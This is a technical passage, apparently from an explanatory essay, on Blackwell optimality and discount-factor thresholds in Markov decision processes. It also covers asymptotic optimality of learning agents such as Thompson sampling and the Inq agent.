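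With infinitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist, even if each state has only two actions. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) gives an example with states 1, 2, 3, …. In state i, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 for a reward of 0.

For any γ, the best plan is to go straight to some state i and stay there, for a discounted value of γ^(i−1)(1 − 1/i). The formula is the same as for Hutter's lazy immortal agent, and the best i again grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A policy that was optimal for every γ near 1 would have to pass through every state without stopping, and would earn no reward.

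A policy with memory can still do well by staying i times in state i before moving on. Its rewards are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on, and both their average and their discounted average tend to 1. This one policy is therefore ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε. No stationary policy is, because an agent that stays in state i forever averages only 1 − 1/i.

The choose-k agent has no ε-Blackwell-optimal policy for any ε below 1/4, because its discounted value tends to 1/4 while the score of any fixed k tends to 0.

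Some problems with infinitely many states have exact Blackwell-optimal policies. The Brown University notes describe a queue with one server and two classes of customers, where class 1 pays more per job. The server can't interrupt a job, so it may be better to stay idle than to start a class 2 job just before a class 1 customer arrives. If the server has enough capacity for everyone, the optimal policy at each interest rate is either to serve everyone, with priority for class 1, or never to serve class 2. At low enough interest rates, serving everyone is best, because delay barely reduces the value of class 1 income and refusing class 2 gives up a steady income. The queue can have any length, but only two policies need to be compared, so their ranking can stop changing once the interest rate is low enough.

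Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999), in *Blackwell optimality in the class of stationary policies in Markov decision chains*, proved that Blackwell optimal policies exist for a broad class of problems with continuous state spaces and unbounded rewards. Their assumptions include ergodicity, which roughly means that the influence of the starting state fades. In a sequel, *Blackwell optimality in the class of all policies in Markov decision chains* (1999), they showed that a policy that is Blackwell optimal among stationary policies is also Blackwell optimal among all policies, including those that depend on history.

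### When an adversary chooses the transitions

In a robust MDP, the agent wants the policy with the highest discounted return when an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set. *Beyond discounted returns*, by Julien Grand-Clément, Marek Petrik and Nicolas Vieille, studies when Blackwell-optimal policies still exist in robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

If the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair, the agent needs to consider only deterministic stationary policies, of which there are finitely many. If each set of possible probabilities also has flat sides and finitely many corners, the adversary needs to consider only the corners. The adversary's best choice then stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

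If the sets have curved boundaries, the adversary can face its own version of the problem with a and a². In one example, the agent has no choices and starts in a state where the reward is 0. The adversary picks the probability α that the agent leaves at each step. After leaving, the agent receives −1 forever with probability at most 1−α, and 0 forever otherwise. A small α makes the bad outcome more likely but delays it. The adversary's best α is about √(1−γ), so its choice keeps moving along the boundary as γ approaches 1.

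The paper then gives the agent two actions, each with its own set, and makes the two boundaries cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. The better action changes at these crossings, so neither action stays optimal and no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

Here, the worst-case value of each deterministic stationary policy converges as γ approaches 1, so a policy with the highest limit satisfies the weaker criterion, ε-Blackwell optimality, for every ε. The deterministic stationary policies with this property are exactly those with the best worst-case long-run average.

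Exact Blackwell optimality holds again if the sets are "definable", meaning they can be described using polynomials, exponentials and the elimination of variables. The worst-case values are then definable functions of γ. Such functions change direction only finitely often, so two different ones cannot keep crossing as γ approaches 1. Sets based on the usual distances between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, are definable. Convexity alone isn't enough. For example, joining infinitely many points on a parabola with straight segments gives a convex curve that meets the parabola infinitely often.

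The outlook is worse if the adversary makes a single choice per state that affects all actions there, because the agent may then need to randomise. Suppose an agent in a state that pays 0 can run or wait, and the adversary fixes a probability q. Running leads to a reward of 0 forever with probability q and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. Waiting leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state.

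For γ near 1, the agent's best policy is to run with probability about √(1−γ) at each step, and its worst-case value tends to 1 as γ → 1. No single policy can match this limit, because an agent that never runs gets nothing if q = 0, and an agent that might run at some step risks ending up at 0 forever whenever q is between 0 and 1. So there is no Blackwell-optimal policy, even though the adversary's set is just an interval.

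### Risk-sensitive agents

A risk-sensitive agent doesn't maximise the expected discounted sum S. It maximises

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)],

where E stands for the expectation. A negative θ makes the agent cautious, and as θ goes to 0 the formula returns to the plain expectation. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why Blackwell's proof fails for such an agent. Discounting shrinks the stakes over time, and a cautious agent cares less about risk when the stakes are small. At step t it behaves as if its θ were θγ^t. The best discounted policy therefore changes over time, and the finite list of stationary policies no longer suffices.

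In their example, simplified here by omitting some small transition probabilities, the agent chooses between a safe and a risky action every second step. The safe action gives 1 now and a 10% chance of 8 at the next step. The risky one gives 0 now and a 50% chance of 8. The expected totals are 1.8 and 4, but at θ = −1 the formula values the actions at about 1.11 and 0.69, so a cautious agent chooses the safe one. It would switch to the risky action at a θ of about −0.58. Discounting brings the agent's effective θ to this value after about 54 steps with γ = 0.99, and after about 540 with γ = 0.999.

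Such an agent's behavior depends on the order of limits. It plays safe at any fixed step once γ is close enough to 1, but for any fixed γ it takes the risk at every late enough step. Without discounting, an agent with θ = −1 should always play safe.

A modified Blackwell theorem, which Pitera and Stettner take from earlier work, still holds. Its simplest form assumes that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. Then, for each step n, there is a threshold such that, for every γ above it, the discounted agent's rule at step n would be optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average if the agent used it forever. The threshold may depend on n, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a single γ at which all of the agent's rules are optimal in this sense.

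Policies that tie for a risk-neutral agent may not tie for a risk-sensitive one. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) gives an example with three actions and rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The first action yields −1 and 1 with probability 0.1 each, the second with 0.2 each, and the third with 0.3 each. The expected reward is always 0, so every policy is Blackwell optimal in the ordinary sense. But always choosing the second action is optimal only for a risk-neutral agent (θ = 0). Any risk aversion favours the first action, whose rewards have the smallest spread.

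### Agents with no natural discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for environments "with no natural, or known, discount factor". In a finite MDP with known probabilities and rewards, the designer doesn't have to pick γ, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists, and the agent doesn't waste a million steps just because doing so leaves the long-run average unchanged.

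A designer who has a discount factor γ but knows only that it is close to 1 can't rely on Blackwell optimality without knowing how close γ must be for the Blackwell optimal policy to be optimal. For example, the policy that loses a million units at the start for an extra millionth of a unit per step is Blackwell optimal, but if the true γ is 0.999999, it recovers only about one unit of the million.

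Under Blackwell optimality, any difference in gain, however small, outweighs any finite loss. *Beyond discounted returns* presents the criterion as a balance between long-term and short-term goals, which is too generous. Its example is medical treatment, where doctors care about both survival and the patient's condition along the way. The criterion works better if rewards eventually stop under every policy, for instance when treatment ends, because all gains are then 0 and a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the expected total reward.

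An agent that has to learn the MDP from data may also be unable to confirm which policy is Blackwell optimal. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + x, where x is unknown. The first policy collects more at the start, so it is Blackwell optimal if x is exactly 0, but the second is Blackwell optimal if x is even slightly positive. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that x is exactly 0.

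Boone and Tuynman prove a general version for communicating MDPs. A learner can stop after finitely many steps and name a Blackwell-optimal policy with any desired confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the nested equations for gain and bias. Naming an average-optimal policy requires the same condition, so the difficulty isn't specific to the stricter optimality criteria.

A learner that never has to declare itself finished can do better. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied when their estimated difference is below a tolerance that shrinks over time, and its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to 0. Choosing the best policy for the estimated model doesn't achieve this. If x is 0, random error keeps pushing the estimate above 0, and each time the learner switches to the wrong policy. In this example the mistake doesn't lower the long-run average reward,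 but the learner loses the extra reward at the start, which was the reason to prefer Blackwell optimality to average reward.

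## How close to one the discount factor must be

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, but the definition does not specify how close. Suppose an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps, with nothing afterwards. The later reward is worth 2γ^100 now, so the agent prefers it when γ is above 2^(−1/100), or about 0.9931. The effective horizon at that point is about 145 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes the immediate reward, because the later one is worth only 0.73 to it.

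How close γ must be to one depends on the size of the rewards as well as the delay. If the delay is still 100 steps but the later reward is 1.01 instead of 2, waiting is best only for γ above about 0.9999, an effective horizon of about 10,000 steps.

### The Blackwell threshold

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced it in 2023 because researchers had often confused it with a number that can be smaller, the discount factor above which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In the example, both are 0.9931.

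They can differ because of ties. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the only Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal from γ = 1/2 on, but the threshold is 3/4. A choice between a stream of zeros and the stream −9, 42, −64, 32, 0, 0, … has the same two values. The discounted sum of the second stream is

−9 + 42γ − 64γ² + 32γ³ = (2γ − 1)(4γ − 3)².

It is positive for every γ above 1/2 except γ = 3/4, where it is 0. The stream of zeros is therefore also optimal at 3/4, and an algorithm that returns an arbitrary optimal policy could return the wrong one. Such ties can occur only at isolated values of γ.

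A more practical problem is that we can infer little from the optimal policy at one γ about the optimal policy nearer to 1. In the earlier choice between 4, −13, 10, 0, 0, … and a stream of zeros, the two streams have equal discounted value at γ = 0.5 and 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. A designer who solved this problem at γ = 0.4 would find the Blackwell-optimal policy, but one who solved it at γ = 0.6 would not. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a Blackwell-optimal policy can be optimal on any number of separate intervals of γ.

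Trying several values of γ doesn't show whether γ is close enough to one. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or leave for a single reward of −1 followed by 0.0001 per step forever. Staying is optimal at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but leaving is optimal for every γ above about 0.9999. To be sure that γ is large enough, a designer needs an upper bound on the threshold above which the optimal policy stops changing.

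### Why the bound must depend on precision

Grand-Clément and Petrik use this same problem, with a general reward ε in place of 0.0001, to show that no bound can depend on the numbers of states and actions alone. Paying is better than staying when

−1 + γε/(1−γ) > 0, that is, when γ > 1/(1+ε).

As ε shrinks, the threshold gets arbitrarily close to 1, even though the problem has only two states, two actions and no randomness. Small transition probabilities also push the threshold toward 1. It can still be arbitrarily close to 1 if we consider only weakly communicating MDPs.

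A bound therefore needs limits on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary. The usual assumption is that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. We can scale fractional rewards up to whole numbers, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With ε = 0.001, for instance, we can use rewards of −1,000 and 1, so W is 1,000.

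### A bound from the distance between roots

Under this assumption, number theory limits how close to 1 the discount factor γ can be when the values of two policies cross. In the simplest case, the difference has the form aγ − b, with whole numbers a and b. Its root is b/a, which is either 1 or at least 1/a away from 1.

The general case works the same way. Two policies tie where the numerator of the difference between their discounted sums is 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, after scaling, this numerator has whole-number coefficients and that γ = 1 is always one of its roots. With n states, its degree N is at most 2n − 1, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most

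L = 2nW · M^(2n) · 4^n.

By a theorem that Siegfried Rump proved in 1979, any two different roots of such a polynomial are more than

η = 1/(2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N)

apart. So no two policies cross between 1 − η and 1, and the Blackwell threshold is below 1 − η.

A simple algorithm is therefore to solve the discounted problem at γ = 1 − η, but η can be extremely small. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, the effective horizon 1/η is about 10^553. Methods whose running time grows with the effective horizon are useless at that scale.

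Linear programming avoids the problem. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For a discounted MDP, the best discounted sums are the smallest numbers V(s) that satisfy

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

for every state s and action a. The running time of standard linear-programming methods depends on how many digits it takes to write γ down, and 553 digits is manageable. Grand-Clément and Petrik's method finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in a number of arithmetic operations of order n⁵a²Q, where a is the number of actions and Q is the number of bits in the problem's description.

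They extended the bound to some robust MDPs, which gave the first algorithm for finding Blackwell-optimal policies in those MDPs. But they knew of no linear program for robust MDPs, so they could not bound the running time in the same way.

### Changing one state at a time

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues greatly reduced these bounds in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (October 2026). They avoid comparing every pair of policies by using the standard fact that, in discounted problems, a policy π is optimal if the agent can't gain by taking a different action once, in any state, and then following π. So if a Blackwell-optimal policy stops being optimal just below the threshold, changing its action in some single state must give the same value at the threshold.

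The gain from such a change in state s is

r(s,a) + γ × the expected V of the next state − V(s),

where V is the discounted sum under π. All the values of V in this formula come from one policy and share one denominator. The difference between two policies' sums brings in two denominators, which roughly doubles the degree of the resulting polynomial. With single changes, the degree is at most n − 1.

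It also helps to use the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ from the Laurent expansion. As γ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0, and 1/ρ is one less than the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). The task is to show that a polynomial in ρ has no positive root very close to 0. If its coefficients are integers with absolute value at most H, the lowest-order non-zero coefficient has absolute value at least 1, and the higher-order terms are too small to cancel that term when 0 < ρ < 1/(2H). In the example with ε = 0.001, the polynomial is 1 − 1,000ρ, whose root is exactly 0.001.

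By bounding the coefficients, Allamigeon and colleagues obtain

1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · B

at the threshold, where B is the largest binomial coefficient in row n+1 of Pascal's triangle and is less than 2^(n+1). This holds with or without random transitions. It also holds for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which only one player acts in each state.

They also construct MDPs whose thresholds are nearly this close to 1. In one, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 0 or pay 2W − 1 for an attempt to reach a distant state that gives 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 moves in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M. If any move fails, the agent is back at the start. (Shifting all rewards by a constant brings them between −W and W without changing the optimal policies.)

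With ten states, W = 10 and M = 10, the agent gives up 19 units of reward on each attempt, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about 19 billion steps. The table compares this example with the two upper bounds.

| Problem | 1/ρ in the example | Upper bound from single changes | Upper bound from pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
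| 2 states, W = 1,000, no randomness | 1,999 | 12,000 | about 2.5 × 10^16 |
| 10 states, W = 10, M = 10 | about 1.9 × 10^10 | about 1.8 × 10^13 | about 10^553 |

The factor M^(n−1) appears in both the example and the new upper bound, so any bound that covers all MDPs must include it. Whether the binomial factor B is necessary is an open question.

### Deterministic problems

The example depends on randomness, because if M is 1, every move succeeds and a long chain only delays the reward by n steps. Allamigeon and colleagues get a threshold very close to 1 without randomness by using long streams of rewards that nearly cancel.

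The coefficients of any integer polynomial can serve as the rewards in such a stream. For example, a cycle of three states with rewards 4, −13 and 10 has the discounted sum (4 − 13γ + 10γ²)/(1−γ³), which equals the value of staying at 0 when γ is 0.5 or 0.8, as before. A polynomial with a root very near 1 therefore gives a deterministic MDP with a threshold very near 1. For some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n, Allamigeon and colleagues find n-state examples in which 1/ρ is above W · exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)).

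Their upper bound for deterministic problems with a fixed W has the form exp(C√n log n) for another constant C. Both expressions grow faster than any power of n, but the gap between them is wide. The proof of the upper bound includes a correction to earlier work by three of the same researchers, who had relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition.

Deterministic problems also need a smaller d for d-sensitive optimality to imply Blackwell optimality. In general, d = n − 2 is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues show that deterministic problems need only d of order √(n(1 + log W)).

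Two policies tie at many rungs only if the difference between their discounted sums vanishes quickly as γ approaches 1. For instance, the stream 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, … has the discounted sum

1 − γ − γ² + γ³ = (1−γ)²(1+γ).

It ties with a stream of zeros at d = −1, 0 and 1, and is better at d = 2. If rewards are bounded, a stream's length must grow at least in proportion to the square of the number of rungs at which it ties. A deterministic policy with n states eventually repeats a cycle of at most n steps, so it can tie at no more than about √n rungs.

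With random transitions, the polynomials' coefficients can grow like M^n. The same argument then gives a rung of order n, which is no improvement.

### Average reward

In deterministic problems, γ can be further from one if the agent only has to maximise its long-run average reward. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that every discount-optimal policy is average optimal once 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8Wn³, even in two-player deterministic games.

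For one agent, a short argument gives the same number. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, split a policy's discounted sum into g/(1−γ), where g is the policy's gain, and a remainder of size at most 4nW. Each gain is the average of whole-number rewards over a cycle of at most n steps, so two different gains differ by at least 1/n². The g/(1−γ) terms therefore put the policy with the higher gain ahead by at least 1/(n²(1−γ)), and the two remainders can offset at most 8nW. That policy has the larger discounted sum whenever 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8Wn³.

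For 100 states and rewards up to 10, this comes to 80 million steps. Allamigeon and colleagues bound the threshold at each rung of the ladder separately. In the same problem, they get a 1/ρ of about 6.7 million for average reward and 163 million for bias. Their general formula for Blackwell optimality gives about 8 × 10^30. (The deterministic bound of the form exp(C√n log n) is better for large n, but its constant isn't explicit.)

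Random transitions remove this advantage of average reward. In the example with one-in-a-billion attempts, an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds and has a gain of 1, while an agent that stays has a gain of 0. Yet staying is discount optimal up to an effective horizon of about 19 billion steps, because the large difference in gain takes so long to show up in the total. Allamigeon and colleagues recount a 2013 result that randomness in a single state can make the required horizon grow exponentially with n, even for average optimality.

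### Computing the policy without choosing γ

A designer can also avoid picking a γ by leaving ρ as a symbol. Giving up a reward of 1 in exchange for ε per step has a discounted sum of ε/ρ − 1. The first coefficient that differs from a sum of 0 is ε, which is positive, so the exchange is better for every small enough ρ, and the designer doesn't need to know how small.

Arie Hordijk, Rommert Dekker and Lodewijk Kallenberg used this idea in 1985. They wrote the MDP as a linear program whose numbers are Laurent series in ρ, and solved it with the simplex method. The method finds all the intervals of discount factors on which one policy stays optimal, including the last interval before 1. It always finishes, but Grand-Clément and Petrik note that it has no useful bound on its running time.

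In 2017, Michael O'Sullivan and Arthur Veinott found a polynomial-time method that starts with average reward and works up through the stricter criteria, solving three ordinary linear programs for each, or 3(n+1) in all. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no implementation of either method and considered both much harder to program than a discounted solver. Newer bounds have made their own approach, solving one discounted problem, more attractive. In the ten-state example, γ now needs about 14 digits instead of more than 550.

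### What strongly polynomial linear programming adds

Until November 2026, all known polynomial-time algorithms for general linear programs were only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in such algorithms may grow with the number of bits in the data. OpenAI then released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

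For a discounted MDP, γ is one of the numbers in the linear program, so the new algorithm's worst-case number of operations is no higher at γ = 1 − 10^−13 than at γ = 0.9, although each operation takes longer when the numbers have more digits. Policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to actions that improve on the current policy, doesn't have this property. Yinyu Ye proved that it is strongly polynomial for any fixed γ, but Asadi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that its usual version can take exponentially many rounds if γ is part of the input, even in deterministic MDPs.

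The average-reward problem is a linear program too, with two unknowns for each state. It minimises the sum of the g(s), subject to

g(s) ≥ the expected g of the next state,

g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + the expected h of the next state

for every state and action. The new algorithm can thus find the best gains and an average-optimal policy without any discount factor, and the number of operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions. The same should hold for Blackwell-optimal policies if it solves the 3(n+1) linear programs in O'Sullivan and Veinott's method.

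### Two-player games

Linear programming doesn't directly solve games with two opposed players, and for a long time nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for them, even with deterministic moves and perfect information. Policy iteration usually works well on these games in practice. In October 2026, Asadi and colleagues explained why by adding random noise to the rewards.

In their model, an adversary picks a deterministic game with rewards between −1 and 1, and each reward then receives independent noise. Near-ties between moves push the Blackwell threshold towards 1, and noise makes them rare. For a given move between two states with the same long-run value, the loss is how much a player gives up by making that move once and then playing optimally, in the limit as γ goes to 1. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance that this loss is positive but below 0.001 is at most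 1%. The noise also makes it unlikely that two states have different but nearly equal long-run values.

The algorithm runs policy iteration at γ = 1 − 1/e, 1 − 1/e², 1 − 1/e³, .... Rare draws of the noise can still put the threshold so close to 1 that the expected value of 1/(1−γ) at the threshold is exponential. Asadi and colleagues therefore add a fallback that limits the number of rounds in the worst case, which makes the expected running time polynomial in the size of the game for a given level of noise.

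This result doesn't extend to random transitions, because policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even with noisy rewards. The example with repeated attempts suggests one reason. Small changes to the penalty for each attempt and to the final reward don't change the one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the agent still needs a horizon of billions of steps.

A polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in perfect-information zero-sum stochastic games, which include games with random transitions, appeared a month later. Kalai (2026) lists it alongside the linear-programming result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. If the algorithm handles discounted games with γ written out in digits, it also yields Blackwell-optimal strategies in polynomial time. It is enough to solve the game with a γ above Allamigeon and colleagues' bound, and the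 number of digits needed to write such a γ grows polynomially with the size of the game.

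## Learning forever with a fixed or lengthening horizon

The Blackwell threshold matters to an agent that knows its MDP. For an agent that has to learn its environment, the limit as time goes to infinity also matters, because its behaviour changes with experience. If a designer fixes a constant γ and then lets time run, the agent may never learn to act as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

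### An arm that is never worth trying

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and an unknown arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0. The agent's prior gives a 1% chance that the unknown arm pays 1, and a single pull would reveal whether it does. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected discounted reward under this prior.

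Pulling the safe arm forever gives a scaled discounted sum of 0.5. Trying the unknown arm once and then sticking to the better arm gives an expected

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × γ × 0.5,

which is more than 0.5 only if γ is above 98/99, or about 0.9899. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is then 99 steps. Trying the arm is worth 0.50005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4951 at γ = 0.98, so an agent with γ = 0.98 pulls the safe arm. It learns nothing about the other arm from doing so. At the next step it has the same beliefs and the same options, and it makes the same choice. If the unknown arm is in fact the good one, the agent earns half of what it could, forever.

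A larger γ solves this problem but not all problems like it. If an arm is good with probability p, the agent tries it only when its effective horizon is longer than (1−p)/p steps, which is 999 steps for p = 0.001. For every γ below 1, there is a p small enough that the agent never tries the arm. Hutter recalls the general result that a Bayes-optimal bandit agent with any fixed γ can keep choosing a worse arm forever.

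The outcome here depends on which limit is taken first. If γ goes to 1 first, the agent tries the arm on its first step. If time goes to infinity first, with γ fixed at 0.98, the agent stays 0.5 short of the best value at every step.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define two versions of eventual success. Let Vₜ be the agent's expected discounted value from step t onward, given the history so far. Let V*ₜ be the highest value any policy could get from the same point in the true environment. Both are on the scale of a single reward.

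- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if V*ₜ − Vₜ goes to 0 as t grows, in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V*ₜ − Vₜ over the first n steps goes to 0 as n grows, again in every environment in the class.

When chance is involved, the convergence must happen with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of time it spends on them goes to zero. The agent with γ = 0.98 meets neither definition, because its gap is 0.5 at every step if the unknown arm is good.

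Many standard exploration methods are asymptotically optimal in MDPs. Asymptotic optimality is harder to achieve in the class of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Such an environment may never return to an earlier state, and its rules may change at step one billion. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, the Bayesian agent of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, was weakly asymptotically optimal for this class. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, a failure similar to that of the agent with γ = 0.98, which never starts exploring.

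### Why exploration has to stop and cannot stop

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments, whatever computable discounting it uses. Their proof uses only two actions, up and down. Suppose up always gives reward 0.5 and down always gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the discount weight, so the agent's value at the start of a run of 29 downs is at most 0.375. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can start such a run only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays down 29 times in a row.

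A second environment is identical until T, but after T, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent sees what it saw in the plain environment, so it never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at 0.5 at most, while playing down from now on would be worth nearly 0.75 or more. Strong optimality therefore requires the agent to stop long exploration in the plain environment but continue it in the altered one, even though it can't tell them apart until it unlocks the reward.

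No computable deterministic agent can be even weakly optimal. If a program can calculate the agent's next action, another program can run an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent always gets 0 when it could always get 1. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying, since the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and designed to defeat it. They add that the argument is stronger if the environment contains another learning agent, because the two could then compete to become more complex.

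Geometric discounting does allow weak optimality if the agent doesn't have to be computable. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln n steps. The first million steps contain around 14 bursts and about 100 exploratory steps, so exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. But the bursts grow longer without limit. With a constant γ, the agent needs to look only a fixed number of steps ahead for any given precision, and the bursts eventually exceed that number. If the agent's current model made it lose a noticeable amount of value often enough, some burst would happen to follow the better policy and expose the error.

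### How randomised agents do better

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a simpler way to explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. (The horizon here is long enough to cover nearly all of the discount weight, and the covered share rises towards 1 over time.)

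In the bandit example, each draw has a 1% chance of producing the environment with the good arm, so even with γ = 0.98 the agent first tries that arm after 100 draws on average. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between V*ₜ and Vₜ goes to 0 for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, even when transitions are random. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. The agent may still make serious mistakes infinitely often, but the chance that it is making one at step t goes to 0.

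This kind of exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with one known arm that gives slightly less than 1 and n other arms, of which exactly one gives 1 and the rest give 0. Suppose the known arm gives 0.99 and there are 1,000 others. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 10 units of reward compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. A designer who trusts the prior and cares about those 1,000 steps would do better with the Bayes-optimal agent, even though it never learns which arm is best.

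Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In the counterexample, the agent can get a reward of 0.5 per step by staying put, or take a two-step detour that earns more only if a path has opened. In one environment the path never opens, and in the others it opens after step 1, 2, 3 and so on. Failed detours never rule out a path that opens later, so the agent keeps drawing such environments and starting the detour. In the environment without a path, the best action after the first step of the detour is to turn back, but the agent has committed to the policy it drew and continues. Each time, its value is below the optimal value by at least γ(1−γ)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although later work has described it as such.

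A randomised agent can avoid the impossibility result by deciding afresh at every step whether to explore, with probability 1/ln t at step t. The proof for deterministic agents relies on a step T after which the agent never again plays down 29 times in a row, but the randomised agent has no such step. The chance that a run of 29 downs starts at step t is about 1/(ln t)²⁹, and these chances add up to infinity because any power of ln t eventually grows more slowly than t, so such runs never stop occurring. The agent's expected value still stays close to the best, because the probability of exploring goes to 0 and so even in the middle of a run of downs the agent expects to return to up almost at once. A probability of 1/t would be too small, because the agent would still explore infinitely often but would play down twice in a row only finitely many times.

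Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, turned this idea into an agent, Inq, for all computable environments, including random ones. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but sometimes it takes a step of an "expedition", an m-step plan chosen to maximize the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. The probability of taking that step is proportional to the expected information, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq makes this random choice again at each step, so it completes an m-step expedition only if it chooses the expedition m times.

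The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal starts from the prior's finite uncertainty, which limits how much information Inq can gain. The probability of exploring must therefore go to 0. Every expedition must also eventually become uninformative, because if one stayed informative, Inq would keep completing it and gain more information than the prior allows. Inq can then predict the results of any m-step plan almost perfectly, so it chooses nearly the best plan and rarely departs from it. The proof assumes a bounded horizon, meaning that for every tolerance, some fixed number of steps covers all but that share of the remaining discount weight, at every age. Geometric discounting satisfies this assumption.

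Inq is not computable for this class, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable agent, randomised or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal there. Inq is computable for a finite class of environments. They also tested an approximate version on grids where the agent has to find a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an older method that also explores for information. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because all the agents could plan only six steps ahead, and Thompson sampling moved at random when it drew an environment with the reward further away than that. These tests provide little evidence about the theorem, since an agent can find a cell on a grid just by visiting new places.

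### Agents that ruin their prospects

Both definitions compare the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position. Once an agent enters an inescapable state with a reward of 0, every policy has a value of 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step.

They reply that no agent can avoid traps in every environment. If one of two indistinguishable doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, either choice is a disaster in one of the two possible environments. A guarantee for all environments therefore can't include avoiding such traps, but it can still require the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up.

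Asymptotic optimality can force an agent into a trap that it expects. Suppose the unknown arm in the bandit example pays 1 forever with probability 0.01, and otherwise breaks the whole machine, which then pays 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent leaves that arm alone at every γ, because 0.01 is less than 0.5. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull it, since otherwise it would fall short in the environment where the arm is good. The pull breaks the machine with probability 0.99, but the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal when that happens. Leike and colleagues likewise argue that such an agent must explore all the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

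### Letting the horizon lengthen

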